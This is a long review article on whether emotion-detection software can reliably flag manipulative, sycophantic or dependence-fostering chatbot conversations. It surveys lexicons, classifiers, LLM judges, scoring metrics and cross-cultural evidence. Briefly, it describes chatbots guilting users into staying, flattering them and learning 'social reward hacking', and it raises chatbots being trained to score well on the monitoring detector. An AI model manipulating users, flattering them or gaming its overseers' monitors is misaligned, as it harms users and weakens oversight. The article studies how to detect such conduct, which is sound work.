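# Can Automated Emotion Detection Reliably Flag Manipulative or Emotionally Exploitative AI Conversations?

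## What emotion detectors do and what overseers want them to flag

Emotion detection, or emotion recognition, uses software to assign an emotion label or score to what a person writes, says or shows on their face. Research on it goes back to the 1990s, when the computer scientist Rosalind Picard named the wider field affective computing. Developers have since used it to test advertisements and monitor drivers' attention. A newer proposal is to use it on conversations with AI chatbots. A detector would track signs of the user's emotions and flag conversations for review or intervention if the chatbot manipulates the user, flatters them into error or makes them dependent. Most of these conversations are text or speech, so detectors for text and speech matter more here than detectors for faces.

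### How a detector works

The simplest detector is a word list, which researchers call an emotion lexicon. Each entry usually pairs a word with an emotion and a score for how strongly the two are associated, as Mohammad (2022) explains in *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons*. A list of sadness words should include both words that mean sad, such as "dejected", and words that only suggest sadness, such as "failure". Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a widely used program, counts how many words in a text fall into each of its categories. Its negative-emotion words include "hate", "hurt" and "tired", according to *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025). Other lists give every word a number, so a detector can average the numbers across a message. One such list, described in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025), covers about 55,000 English words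 and phrases. Simple counting ignores word order, so "I am not happy" scores as a happy sentence unless a programmer adds a rule for "not".

A trained classifier takes in the whole sentence. Its developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and adjust its weights until its outputs come close to the labels people have given thousands of messages. The classifier then produces a score for each emotion, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or a no. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias et al., 2020) trained BERT, an early Google language model, in this way on 58,000 Reddit comments labelled for 27 emotions.

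Speech models work in much the same way. In *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, Halmai and Gosztolya (2026) started with WavLM, a network already trained on 94,000 hours of recordings, and trained it further on 104 hours of English podcast clips averaging about six seconds each. The model gives three numbers per clip, and training reduced the squared difference between those numbers and human raters' average scores.

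The newest kind, the LLM judge, is a large language model that needs no separate training on emotion labels. The developer gives it a message and a question written in ordinary language. One prompt in *BRIGHTER*, by Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), starts with eight worked examples, then tells the model to look for a named emotion such as anger, explain its reasoning briefly and finish with yes or no. The same method can find affective cues, which are observable signs that may bear on emotion or attachment. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) had a judge check whether the chatbot used a pet name such as "honey".

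Some systems combine these designs. In *Beyond Text*, Hu and Choi (2026) measured the loudness, pitch and speed of each utterance and described them in words, from "very low" to "very high". They then gave a language model this description, the transcript and up to twelve earlier utterances.

### Where the labels come from

Trained detectors learn from labels, which are also needed to check an LLM judge's answers. These labels usually come from people who don't know the writer. For *GoEmotions*, three raters read each comment without information about its author or forum and selected the emotions they thought the writer was expressing. If no two agreed on an emotion, two more raters read the comment. In the end, at least two raters agreed on a label for 94 percent of the comments, and at least three did for 31 percent.

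Muhammad and colleagues collected emotion labels for texts in 28 languages. They state that the labels record perceived emotion, "what emotion most people think the speaker might have felt", which may differ from what the speaker did feel. Raters scored each emotion from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and an emotion counts as present if at least two raters gave it 1 or more and the average score exceeds 0.5. For example, if five people score a message 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 for sadness, the average is 0.6 and the message is labeled "sad". If the first rater had given it a 1 instead, the average would be 0.4 and the message would not get the label, even though two of the five raters would still have seen sadness.

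Speech datasets follow similar rules. In MSP-Podcast, the English collection that Halmai and Gosztolya used, an average of 6.7 people rated each clip, according to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026). Researchers take the majority vote for the emotion category and average the numerical ratings. They often drop clips that raters could not agree on, as *MATER* (2025) did, so the most ambiguous speech is not tested. Hu and Choi used IEMOCAP, an older collection in which ten actors perform 151 dialogues, some scripted and some improvised.

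A few datasets take the label from the person who had the emotion. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) used 251 different emotions that writers disclosed in their own posts, with no outside raters.

The labels also differ in form. Some are named categories, such as anger or joy, and a dataset may offer six of them or several dozen. Others are numbers on a scale. The two most common scales are valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and activation (which many papers call arousal), from calm to excited. Many researchers add a third, dominance, for how much in control a person is. Mohammad gave raters "party" as an example of a positive and active word, "flower" as a positive and inactive one, and "murderer" as a negative and active one.

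Categories match the way people talk about their feelings, but similar ones are easy to confuse. When Hu and Choi prompted two GPT models, the models mistook anger for frustration in roughly half to three quarters of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Scales avoid that problem because anger and frustration both get a low valence score, but they also merge states that an overseer might want to keep apart, such as fear and rage, which are both unpleasant and high in arousal.

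### How researchers score a detector

Published accuracy figures come in several kinds, and an invented example shows how they differ. Human raters and a detector each score the user's valence in the same ten conversations, from 1 (very unpleasant) to 7 (very pleasant), and label whether the user is in distress. The detector labels the user as distressed whenever its valence score is 3 or lower.

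| Invented conversation | Raters: distress? | Detector: distress? | Raters' valence | Detector's valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A breakup | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| Fear before surgery | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| A quarrel with a sister | yes | yes | 3 | 1 |
| "I'm fine, honestly" | yes | no | 3 | 4 |
| A sad scene for a novel | no | yes | 4 | 2 |
| An essay on depression | no | yes | 4 | 3 |
| A soup recipe | no | no | 5 | 4 |
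| Travel plans | no | no | 5 | 4 |
| A new job | no | no | 6 | 5 |
| A wedding speech | no | no | 6 | 5 |

Precision is the share of the detector's flags that are right. It flagged five conversations and the raters agree on three, so precision is 3/5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of true cases that it flagged: three of four, or 0.75. A detector can buy recall by flagging nearly everything, or precision by flagging only the plainest cases, and F1 penalises both tricks by combining the two figures:

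F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here that gives 0.67. A detector that handles many emotions has a separate F1 for each. *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024) defines macro F1 as the plain average of these scores, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. Weighted F1 gives common emotions more weight.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. The raters and the detector agree on seven conversations of ten. But the raters said yes to 40 percent and the detector to 50 percent, and two parties answering at random in those proportions would agree half the time (0.4 × 0.5 for yes, plus 0.6 × 0.5 for no). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

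κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers also use it to measure how well two human raters agree.

Scales need a different measure, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). Ordinary correlation, *r*, shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. In the table it is 0.87, which looks excellent, yet the detector's scores are on average a full point too gloomy. The CCC takes that into account:

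CCC = 2*r*σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

The μ's are the two averages (4 and 3), and the σ's are the standard deviations, which measure how widely each set of scores spreads. The result is 0.70, but it would be 0.86 without the one-point gap between the averages. That gap matters when setting a cut-off, because a detector that ranks users perfectly but scores them all as unhappier than they are will still flag too many.

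Scores on real data depend heavily on how fine the distinctions are. The BERT classifier of Demszky and colleagues reached an average F1 of 0.46 on its full set of emotions, 0.64 when they merged the emotions into six broad groups, and 0.69 when it only had to sort comments by sentiment. Training on the task can help a small model outscore a much larger one. On acted dialogues, Hu and Choi got a weighted F1 of 0.73 from a small LLaMA model after extra training, and 0.60 from GPT-5-mini with a prompt and a few examples. Prompt wording can also change the score. When Muhammad and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B the same question in three ways, its score on English texts ranged from 62 to 66 out of 100.

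A detector may also measure one scale well and another badly. Hu and Choi's best model for valence reached a CCC of 0.78 on that scale but only 0.47 on activation. The human raters had also agreed most closely on valence. An earlier system, which learned from the sound itself rather than a verbal description of it, had reached 0.74 on activation for the same recordings but did worse on valence.

### What overseers are looking for

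The companies, researchers and regulators who oversee chatbots have three main problems in view.

Manipulation influences a person by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving them reasons, though philosophers dispute its exact boundaries. For example, a companion chatbot manipulates a user if it answers "goodnight" by saying the user is abandoning it, so that guilt keeps them talking.

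Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. For example, a chatbot might call a user's business plan brilliant even though it leaves out the rent.

Emotional dependence is relying on a chatbot for emotional needs in a way that is hard to cut back and that harms or displaces other parts of life. For example, someone might take every worry to the chatbot, try to stop but fail, and no longer call the friends they used to confide in.

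Companies have a particular reason to look for manipulative or exploitative conversations, because their own training methods may cause some of them. A model trained on users' ratings can learn to flatter users to get better ratings. Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, call this risk "social reward hacking". Researchers want to know how common manipulative conversations are and whether they harm people. Regulators need evidence to enforce rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques to cause significant harm.

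There are too many chatbot conversations for overseers to review by hand. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users when Phang and colleagues wrote in early 2025, and their study alone covered over 3 million conversations. At one minute each, a single reader working 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to read them. Reading them would also expose what people had told a chatbot in private, so the team used software to classify them and had no human look at the conversations. Any overseer working at this scale needs an automatic filter, and emotion detectors already exist, cost little to run and give every message a score.

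### The argument for using emotion detectors

Manipulation, sycophancy and dependence are not themselves emotions. The first two describe what the chatbot does, and the third is a pattern in a user's life. To get from "this user sounds distressed" or "this user sounds delighted" to "this conversation is exploitative", an overseer has to assume several things along the way. Set out in full, the case for emotion detection rests on five premises:

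1. **The detector reads felt emotion.** Its label or score matches what the user would sincerely report feeling.
2. **It does so across cultures and languages.** A score means the same thing for a user in Lagos writing Yoruba as for one in Ohio writing English.
3. **Exploitative conversations differ emotionally from harmless ones.** The user who hears that a flawed plan is brilliant shows some emotion, or some sequence of emotions, that a user with a sound plan and honest praise does not.
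4. **The score is precise enough to act on.** Enough of the flags are right, and few enough cases slip through, to justify stepping into one particular person's conversation.
5. **The score stays informative once it is used.** It still tracks exploitation after companies have begun training chatbots to score well on it and users have learned that software is reading their mood.

If all five premises hold, an overseer can run the detector over every conversation and trust what it flags. The argument could also work with a weaker first premise. If exploited users wrote or sounded different from other users regardless of what they felt, a detector that picked up only outward expression would still be useful, but the argument would then depend more on the third premise.

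## Can a detector tell what a user feels?

A single message can involve three emotions. Suppose someone whose partner has just moved out tells a chatbot, "I'm fine, honestly." The felt emotion is the sadness they would admit to if they answered sincerely. The expressed emotion is the calm they mean to convey. The perceived emotion is whatever a reader, human or machine, thinks they feel, which could be calm, sadness or irritation. The first premise requires a detector to recover the sadness, but most detectors learn from perceived emotion because strangers labelled their training data. How well they can identify felt emotion therefore depends largely on how closely strangers' judgements match what people report about themselves.

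### Faces

Psychologists have argued longest about whether faces reveal feelings. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) tested what they call the common view that people scowl in anger, smile in happiness and so on, reliably enough for an observer to infer the feeling from the face. They focused on six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and drew on studies of infants, children, people born blind and adults in many cultures. The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's news release *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

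Inferring anger from a scowl depends mainly on reliability, which is how often people make the expected face when they have the emotion, and specificity, which is how rarely they make it when they don't. One meta-analysis that Barrett and colleagues report pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 19 percent of emotional episodes, with a range of 15 to 25 percent across individual emotions. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's lead author, said in the news release that people scowl about 25 percent of the time when they are angry. When angry, they may also cry, smile or gasp, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

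Specificity matters as much as reliability. In an invented example, someone makes 1,000 video calls, is angry in 100 of them and scowls in 25 of those. If they also scowl in 45 (5 percent) of the other 900 calls, only 25 of their 70 scowls (36 percent) mean anger. If they scowl in just 1 percent of the other calls, the share rises to 74 percent. Most published studies don't report how often people make the expected face without having the emotion, so this calculation is hard to do with real data.

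Defenders of basic emotions hold that certain emotions evolved typical facial expressions, but they allow for variation. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) doubt this view but state it fairly in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*. On this view, people need not scowl every time they are angry, as long as they scowl often enough when angry, and rarely otherwise, for an observer to infer anger from a scowl. Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied to the 2019 review in the same journal, arguing that facial expressions are meaningful even if they don't match six emotions one to one, and that researchers should also record the voice, head and body. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* supports them with an analysis of 45,231 videos of people's reactions, which found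 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

A real pattern across 45,231 videos can still be too weak for judging what one person feels from their face, and an overseer has to judge one user at a time. The two camps mostly agree on this. Barrett and colleagues quote Keltner himself, writing with Cordaro in 2017, as saying that no set of facial movements or vocal cues corresponds one to one with every experience of an emotion.

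Even actors, who want an audience to understand them, vary a good deal in how their faces express the same emotion. Le Mau and colleagues studied 604 photographs of professional actors performing detailed scenarios. Hundreds of volunteers rated which emotions each scenario would evoke, and three experts coded the actors' facial muscle movements. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with at least moderate reliability and specificity.

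People may be even harder to read when they are talking to a machine. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each hold two conversations with a robot that ran on GPT-4, then asked them what they had felt. Software that analysed their faces matched their answers 23.8 percent of the time, compared with the 16.7 percent expected from guessing among its six emotions. Many users kept a serious, concentrated "poker face" while they felt calm or interested. In five of the eight conversations where users said they had felt attentive, the software reported disgust.

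### Posts checked against their authors

Analyzing text avoids the problem of people hiding their facial expressions, but writers can leave things out too. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from the 123 Americans who wrote them. The writers ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed, using the same 27 emotions (plus "neutral") as *GoEmotions*. Six strangers and five language models then labelled the posts. Three of the strangers shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these.

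The language models reached a macro F1 of 0.40 against the writers' own labels, compared with 0.32 for strangers similar to the writers and 0.28 for dissimilar strangers. The models had higher recall than the similar strangers (0.50 against 0.29) but the same precision, 0.38. For a typical emotion, about six in ten of the models' labels were wrong according to the writer.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the task was easier than an overseer's. The labels recorded what the post expressed, so if someone had hidden their sadness, a reader who missed it still counted as correct.

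Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, measured felt, expressed and perceived emotion together. They gathered 7,200 posts, each with both text and an image, from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland. Participants recalled events that had made them feel a given emotion, such as anger, and supplied the posts they had written about those events. They labelled what they had felt during each event and, separately, what the post expressed. For 1,440 of the posts, three readers then tried to infer the participant's answers.

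Scored against another reader's labels, readers averaged an F1 of 0.57. Against the author's labels, readers scored 0.47, a model trained on the other posts scored 0.51, and a small language model without such training scored 0.49. So the software identified what the author meant to convey about as well as strangers did, which was not very well.

In about one post in ten, the main emotion the author felt differed from the main one they expressed. This happened most with posts that expressed disgust, surprise or anger (13 to 15 percent) and least with joy (2 percent). On these mismatched posts, F1 fell by 0.25 for readers and 0.21 for the trained model, even though they only had to identify the expressed emotion. Authors tended to leave out negative feelings and rarely added feelings they hadn't had. These omissions are especially bad for an overseer looking for hidden distress, because the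 feelings left out are the ones the overseer needs to find.

Much of the difficulty came from missing facts. Bagdon and colleagues asked readers to describe the event behind each post and compared their answers with the writers' own descriptions. Readers reached an F1 of 0.61 in the quarter of cases where the two descriptions were most alike, and 0.34 in the quarter where they were least alike. A model scored 0.51 when given the post's text and 0.60 when given the writer's description of the event instead, so it was still wrong in many cases even with a full account. Detectors may do somewhat better on chatbot conversations, where users often explain what happened over several turns.

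### Why agreement is not accuracy

Developers usually check a detector against human labels. A high score shows that the detector matches those labels, which doesn't prove that it reads feelings. Barrett and colleagues complain that researchers often call such agreement "accuracy". An overseer needs validity, meaning that the measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Raters can agree almost perfectly on labels that don't match what the user feels.

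In an invented set of 100 messages, 20 come from users who are upset. Ten of those users say so plainly. The other ten write something like "I'm fine, honestly", and every rater believes them. Ten more users write furious messages but are only venting and aren't upset, and every rater marks them as upset. A detector that copies the raters exactly has an F1 of 1.0 against their labels. Measured against what users feel, 10 of its 20 flags are right and it finds 10 of the 20 upset users, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Its kappa with the users' own reports is 0.38. Adding raters would not change these scores, because they all make the same mistakes.

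In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) asked 179 people to play customers in written customer service chats with what looked like a chatbot, although a human operator wrote the replies. Three outside annotators labelled the emotions in one conversation per person, and the participants labelled their own. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle several raters and several labels per message. Alpha was 0.61 among the annotators but averaged only 0.21 between the annotators and the participants.

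Gratitude shows how the gap can arise. The annotators agreed on it almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.96, but in 56 percent of the cases where an annotator or the participant reported gratitude, only an annotator did. The annotators probably relied on words such as "thank you", which customers also type out of politeness. For fear and relief, only the participant reported the emotion in more than 70 percent of cases. The participants were role-playing, so they may have felt less of what they wrote than real customers would, and the gap may be smaller in real complaints.

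A model that imitates observers can miss the same feelings they miss. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a model that analyses images described the emotions of people working with a robot. Its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.86 to observers' labels but 0.69 to the people's own reports. The two figures come from separate experiments, and in the second, people reported their feelings only after the task ended, so faulty memory may explain part of the difference.

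These shared mistakes differ from ordinary label noise, which comes from raters who disagree or slip. Ordinary noise is common too. The annotators who agreed so well on gratitude had an alpha of 0.31 for annoyance, 0.27 for fear and 0.07 for relief. Adding raters can reduce this noise, because individual slips tend to cancel out, but it can't do much about mistakes that everyone makes. When Bagdon and colleagues replaced single readers with a majority vote of three, F1 against the author's labels rose only from 0.47 to 0.48.

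Giordano, Giacomelli and Graziosi (2026) point out in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* that the label in acted speech is often just the emotion that researchers asked the speaker to perform. Such a label doesn't record what the speaker felt or what listeners heard. Giordano and colleagues add that researchers have found mismatches between the performed and the heard emotion even in widely used collections. In the Italian collection they studied, every clip has both the requested emotion and the judgements of five listeners. Their models mostly confused the same pairs of emotions that the listeners did.

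A single label may also be too coarse to describe what people feel. *Semantic Differentiation in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) tested this with film clips, each meant to evoke one emotion. Viewers felt that emotion 97 percent of the time, but 89 percent of the time they also felt others, and more than a fifth of the time one of the others was the strongest. A dataset that labelled each viewer with the clip's intended emotion would therefore often miss the one they felt most.

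### Speech, and whether the subject matters to the speaker

A speaker's voice might reveal feelings that their words don't. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested this by taking models trained on strangers' ratings of podcast clips and applying them to two datasets in which speakers had also rated themselves. In MuSE, people gave unscripted monologues of about two minutes and rated their feelings straight afterwards. In IEMOCAP, the collection of acted dialogues that Hu and Choi used, the actors rated themselves later, after watching their own recordings.

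The table gives the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for each comparison. The voice model analyses the sound and the text model a transcript.

| Comparison | MuSE activation | MuSE valence | IEMOCAP activation | IEMOCAP valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers with speakers | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Voice model with observers | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Voice model with speakers | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
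| Text model with observers | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Text model with speakers | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

On MuSE, the voice model was fairly good at predicting how excited speakers sounded to other people, but its predictions had almost no relation to how excited the speakers said they felt. More training on observers' labels is unlikely to fix that, because the observers' ratings didn't match the speakers' either. The match was better for valence, at around 0.3. The IEMOCAP scores are higher, but they are a poor guide to ordinary users because the speakers were actors performing emotions for others to recognise. The actors also rated themselves from a recording, which put them in much the same position as any other viewer.

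The most encouraging result for defenders of emotion detection is that a language model's valence scores agreed best with speakers' own ratings when the content mattered most to them. El-Tawil and colleagues sorted the recordings by how much the content mattered to the speaker, on a scale from 1 to 5. On MuSE, the CCC between the model's scores and the speakers' ratings was 0.8 at level 5, 0.49 at level 4, and nearly zero at levels 1 and 2. On IEMOCAP, it was 0.7 at level 5, 0.65 at level 4, and about 0.25 at levels 1 and 2.

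This is the best reply to the evidence so far, because emotional conversations with a chatbot are often personal. Someone who tells a companion app about their divorce is talking about real events that affect them deeply. If detectors mostly fail on small talk and hypothetical questions, their average scores understate how well they would work in the conversations that worry overseers most.

The evidence for the reply is weak, though. A language model, gpt-oss-20B, estimated how much the content mattered to the speakers from their words alone, without anyone asking them. The researchers checked a random tenth of its scores for obvious errors. The same model made the valence predictions that did so well at level 5. It may have given its highest scores to passages where speakers stated their emotion plainly, which would make its success on them less surprising.

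Another concern is that people probably give more extreme ratings when a subject matters to them, and errors of the same size lower the CCC less when ratings are more spread out. The near-zero correlation between significance and valence on MuSE (0.01) doesn't rule this out, because very happy and very unhappy passages would cancel out. MuSE also has only 273 monologues to divide among the five levels, and the other dataset is acted.

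### Tests in conversations with an AI

The robot study is one of the few studies that compare a detector with users' own reports from conversations with an AI. Besides analysing faces, Dragut and colleagues had GPT-4 name the user's main emotion from the dialogue, and it matched the user's answer 45 percent of the time. That is well above the result for faces, but users reported happiness after 14 of the 40 conversations, so a program that always answered "happiness" would have scored 35 percent. GPT-4 identified 12 of the 14 happy cases but missed most of the calm and attentive ones.

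It also tended to confuse the subject of a story with the mood of the person telling it. Users who recalled once being scared or disgusted often got a negative label, although they were at ease by the end of the conversation. This fault would be a problem on a chatbot platform, where people often discuss novels, news and other people's problems.

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, under more realistic conditions. For 14 days, 19 adults used a support chatbot whenever they liked, for a total of 1,093 sessions. In each session they described an event by text or voice and rated their valence, activation and dominance (how much in control they felt) from 1 to 9. They gave these ratings before the chatbot replied, so that session's reply could not influence them, and they never saw the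 model's numerical estimates.

The model's valence estimates correlated with the users' ratings at 0.67 and were off by 1.2 points on average. Estimates from a word list correlated at 0.32 on the same descriptions. Most of the improvement came from the model itself, not from the special prompt based on a psychological theory of how people evaluate events. Without that prompt, the correlation was still 0.64. For dominance the model's correlation was 0.54. For activation it was only 0.24, though the model worked from transcripts even when people spoke, so it couldn't use tone of voice.

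For valence, this is the strongest support for the first premise. A current model can estimate roughly how pleasant or unpleasant someone feels when they set out to describe an event in their life. It is much worse at distinguishing whether an unhappy user is agitated or flat, and an overseer might want to treat the two differently. A correlation of 0.67 means that the estimates account for a little under half of the variation in users' ratings (0.67² ≈ 0.45). That may be enough to track an average, but an estimate for one person on one evening could still be far off.

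The study's conditions were also easier for the model than an overseer's would be. Before the study began, each user answered seven questions about their life and habits and gave the model an example event with their own ratings. The chatbot also kept a running record of its earlier mistakes about them. A company scanning ordinary conversations would usually have none of this, and many of its users would never describe how their day went. The researchers also excluded anyone in psychological or psychiatric treatment, who may be among the users an overseer most wants to protect.

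In interviews, eight of the 19 users said the chatbot got the general direction of their feelings right but the strength wrong. "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad," one explained. Another began to soften her wording so the chatbot wouldn't exaggerate how she felt. A more worrying error came after the chatbot gave its advice, when the model's new estimates of users' activation were 1.1 points too low on average, meaning it rated people as calmer than they said they were. A company that relied on a chatbot's own readings to check whether it was upsetting people could have the same problem.

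A company also can't check a detector's accuracy by asking users whether the chatbot understands them. Quan and colleagues found almost no relation between how well users felt understood and how accurately their moods were estimated. Part of the reason may be that 96 percent of the ratings were 5 or higher out of 7, which leaves little variation to explain. But users also said they felt understood because the chatbot asked questions and acknowledged their feelings before it gave advice, which a chatbot can do without estimating anyone's mood correctly.

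All these tests treat the user's report as correct, but sometimes it isn't. Barrett and colleagues note that people can have an emotion without being aware of it, and that some people have alexithymia, a condition that makes it hard to put feelings into words. So when a detector and a user disagree, the detector may be right.

Self-report is harder to use as a check on a chatbot's reading of a user's emotions when the chatbot helps produce the report. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026) describes people who reported their emotions by chatting with a bot. Some had no clear feeling to report and wanted the bot to help them work out what they felt. One kept asking why they felt sleepy and bored in the morning. If a chatbot suggests an answer and the user accepts it, the user's report is no longer independent of the chatbot's reading.

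## How culture and language change the reading

Li and colleagues and Bagdon and colleagues both checked posts with the people who wrote them, but all of those posts came from the United States, the UK or Ireland. Chatbot companies have users almost everywhere, and the second premise requires a score to mean the same thing for every user. Researchers use the term "cultural variance" for three separate obstacles to this.

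The same event can arouse different emotions in different countries. For *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked people in six countries how they would feel if their parents arranged a marriage for them without asking. The majority answer was anger in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and no particular emotion in India, Ethiopia, Germany and Mexico. GPT-4 answered "anger" for all six, even though the prompt named the country.

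People can also express the same emotion differently. Two users are equally miserable after losing their jobs. One types "I'm devastated". The other types "Things have been slightly difficult lately", because people where she grew up play down their troubles in front of strangers. A detector that relies on strong words will give her a much lower distress score.

Observers can read the same words differently. Suppose a user types "You're a fool" after a chatbot makes a joke. Among Black Americans the phrase often signals banter, while White readers may take it as an insult, as Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*. A detector trained on outsiders' labels will learn the outsiders' reading. Observers also read body language differently. For *ARBEE* (2018), more than 300 people labelled the emotions in each of nine video clips, and their answers varied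 with their ethnicity far more often than with their age or gender.

### Predicting how people react to an event

The largest test of the first problem is CEDAR, which Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tears or Cheers?*. It has 1,566 short scenes in each of seven languages, or 10,962 in all, and 400 of the scenes come with a picture. GPT-4.5 turned collections of facts about customs and manners into about 42,000 candidate stories, each with a question about how someone in it feels, and another model removed any words that gave the emotion away.

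Three language models then guessed the emotion in each story while posing as native speakers of each language. The researchers discarded stories that drew the same guesses in every language. From each cluster of similar stories that remained, they kept the one whose guesses differed most between languages. At least five native speakers of each language then chose one of 14 emotions for every story, and the majority choice became the correct answer. In one story, relatives greet each other with kisses on the cheek after months apart. Arabic, Hindi and Swahili speakers chose happiness, while Chinese and Japanese speakers chose embarrassment.

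Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average accuracy on the text scenes, at 47 percent. The table compares three models with a program that always gives the most common answer in each language, which readers can work out from the published label counts.

| Language (text scenes) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
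| English | 62% | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| Arabic | 50% | 51% | 47% | 22% |
| Chinese | 48% | 43% | 40% | 21% |
| Hindi | 44% | 51% | 47% | 17% |
| Swahili | 38% | 46% | 50% | 18% |
| Spanish | 34% | 53% | 45% | 22% |
| Japanese | 30% | 36% | 43% | 28% |

Claude had the highest score in English but did barely better in Japanese than a program that always answers "embarrassment". All 17 models chose embarrassment less often than native speakers did. Claude also chose anger 2.8 times as often as native speakers, which would be a serious fault in software meant to find upset users. Claude's low score in Spanish does not fit well with the idea that models simply do worse on cultures further from the West.

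In some of these errors, the model picked the native speakers' second choice. When Dai and colleagues counted these answers as correct, Claude's macro F1 was 0.63 in English and 0.58 in Japanese. GPT-4o still had a wide gap between the languages, at 0.76 and 0.59.

CEDAR does not estimate how often a detector would be wrong in everyday use. The researchers chose its scenes because they expected cultures to differ on them, and most conversations are probably easier. Claude and Gemini also helped select the scenes before being tested on them. The scenes contain no emotion words, so a model has to guess from the event alone, whereas chatbot users often hint at how they feel. The low scores matter most for users who describe what happened without mentioning their feelings.

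CuLEmo, a smaller and simpler test by Belay and colleagues, has 400 questions of the form "How would you feel if...?", written in English and translated into five other languages. At least five people from each country chose from five emotions and "neutral". The majority answers from any two countries matched on only 29 to 55 percent of the questions.

The accuracy figures should be interpreted carefully because 87 percent of the German answers were "neutral". A program that always answered "neutral" would therefore beat every model on the German questions, where the best model scored 72 percent. It would also beat GPT-4 on the Emirati questions, by 58 percent to 55. The Indian questions are a better test of cultural knowledge because their answers were more varied, and no model scored above 41 percent on them.

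Newer models have the same kind of gap. In *ArtECulture*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) collected the emotions that native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic reported for 6,792 artworks. All three groups agreed on the main emotion for only 14 percent of the works. Of 16 models tested on predicting each group's answer, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most accurate overall, at 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, which estimated users' valence fairly well in Quan and colleagues' study, scored 59 percent for English speakers, 51 for Chinese and 33 for Arabic. GPT-5.5 scored 59, 42 and 32. Every model did best on English speakers and nearly all did worst on Arabic speakers, though predicting reactions to paintings is very different from reading emotion in chat messages.

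### Reading what people write

BRIGHTER, the 28-language collection by Muhammad and colleagues, is closer to an overseer's task because the models must detect emotion in a given text. Fluent speakers labelled its nearly 100,000 texts. The best of five language models reached a macro F1 of 80 out of 100 in Hindi, 77 in Russian and 66 in English, but only 33 in Swahili, 27 in Yoruba and 20 in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique.

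Differences in the kind of text also contribute to these gaps. The English texts are social media posts and the Yoruba ones are news, while much of the Algerian Arabic comes from a translated novel. The Hindi texts are emotional sentences that people were asked to make up on set topics, which probably explains why models did better in Hindi than in English. The labels also differ in quality, since 122 people worked on the English texts but only three on most of the African sets.

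Mozambican Portuguese and Emakhuwa allow a fairer comparison because the Emakhuwa texts are translations of the Portuguese ones, so the content is nearly identical. Qwen2.5-72B scored 40 on the Portuguese texts and 20 on the Emakhuwa texts.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones probably do better. But *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (2026), which uses the BRIGHTER labels, still warns of higher error rates in languages with little training data. It recommends human review and checks by people who know the language community.

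Instructions in the user's own language can make a model less accurate than instructions in English. On CEDAR's Japanese picture scenes, Gemma3-27B was right 30 percent of the time with Japanese instructions, 39 percent with Arabic ones and 44 percent with English ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that the local language may bring out stereotypes, but they ran this test on only two models. A simpler explanation is that models follow English instructions better. Muhammad and colleagues also found that English instructions usually worked better, especially for languages such as Hausa and Emakhuwa. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, predicted Chinese speakers' answers correctly 50 percent of the time when asked in English and 39 percent when asked in Chinese. So an overseer should probably write an LLM judge's instructions in English, whatever language the user writes in,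 and test that choice for each language.

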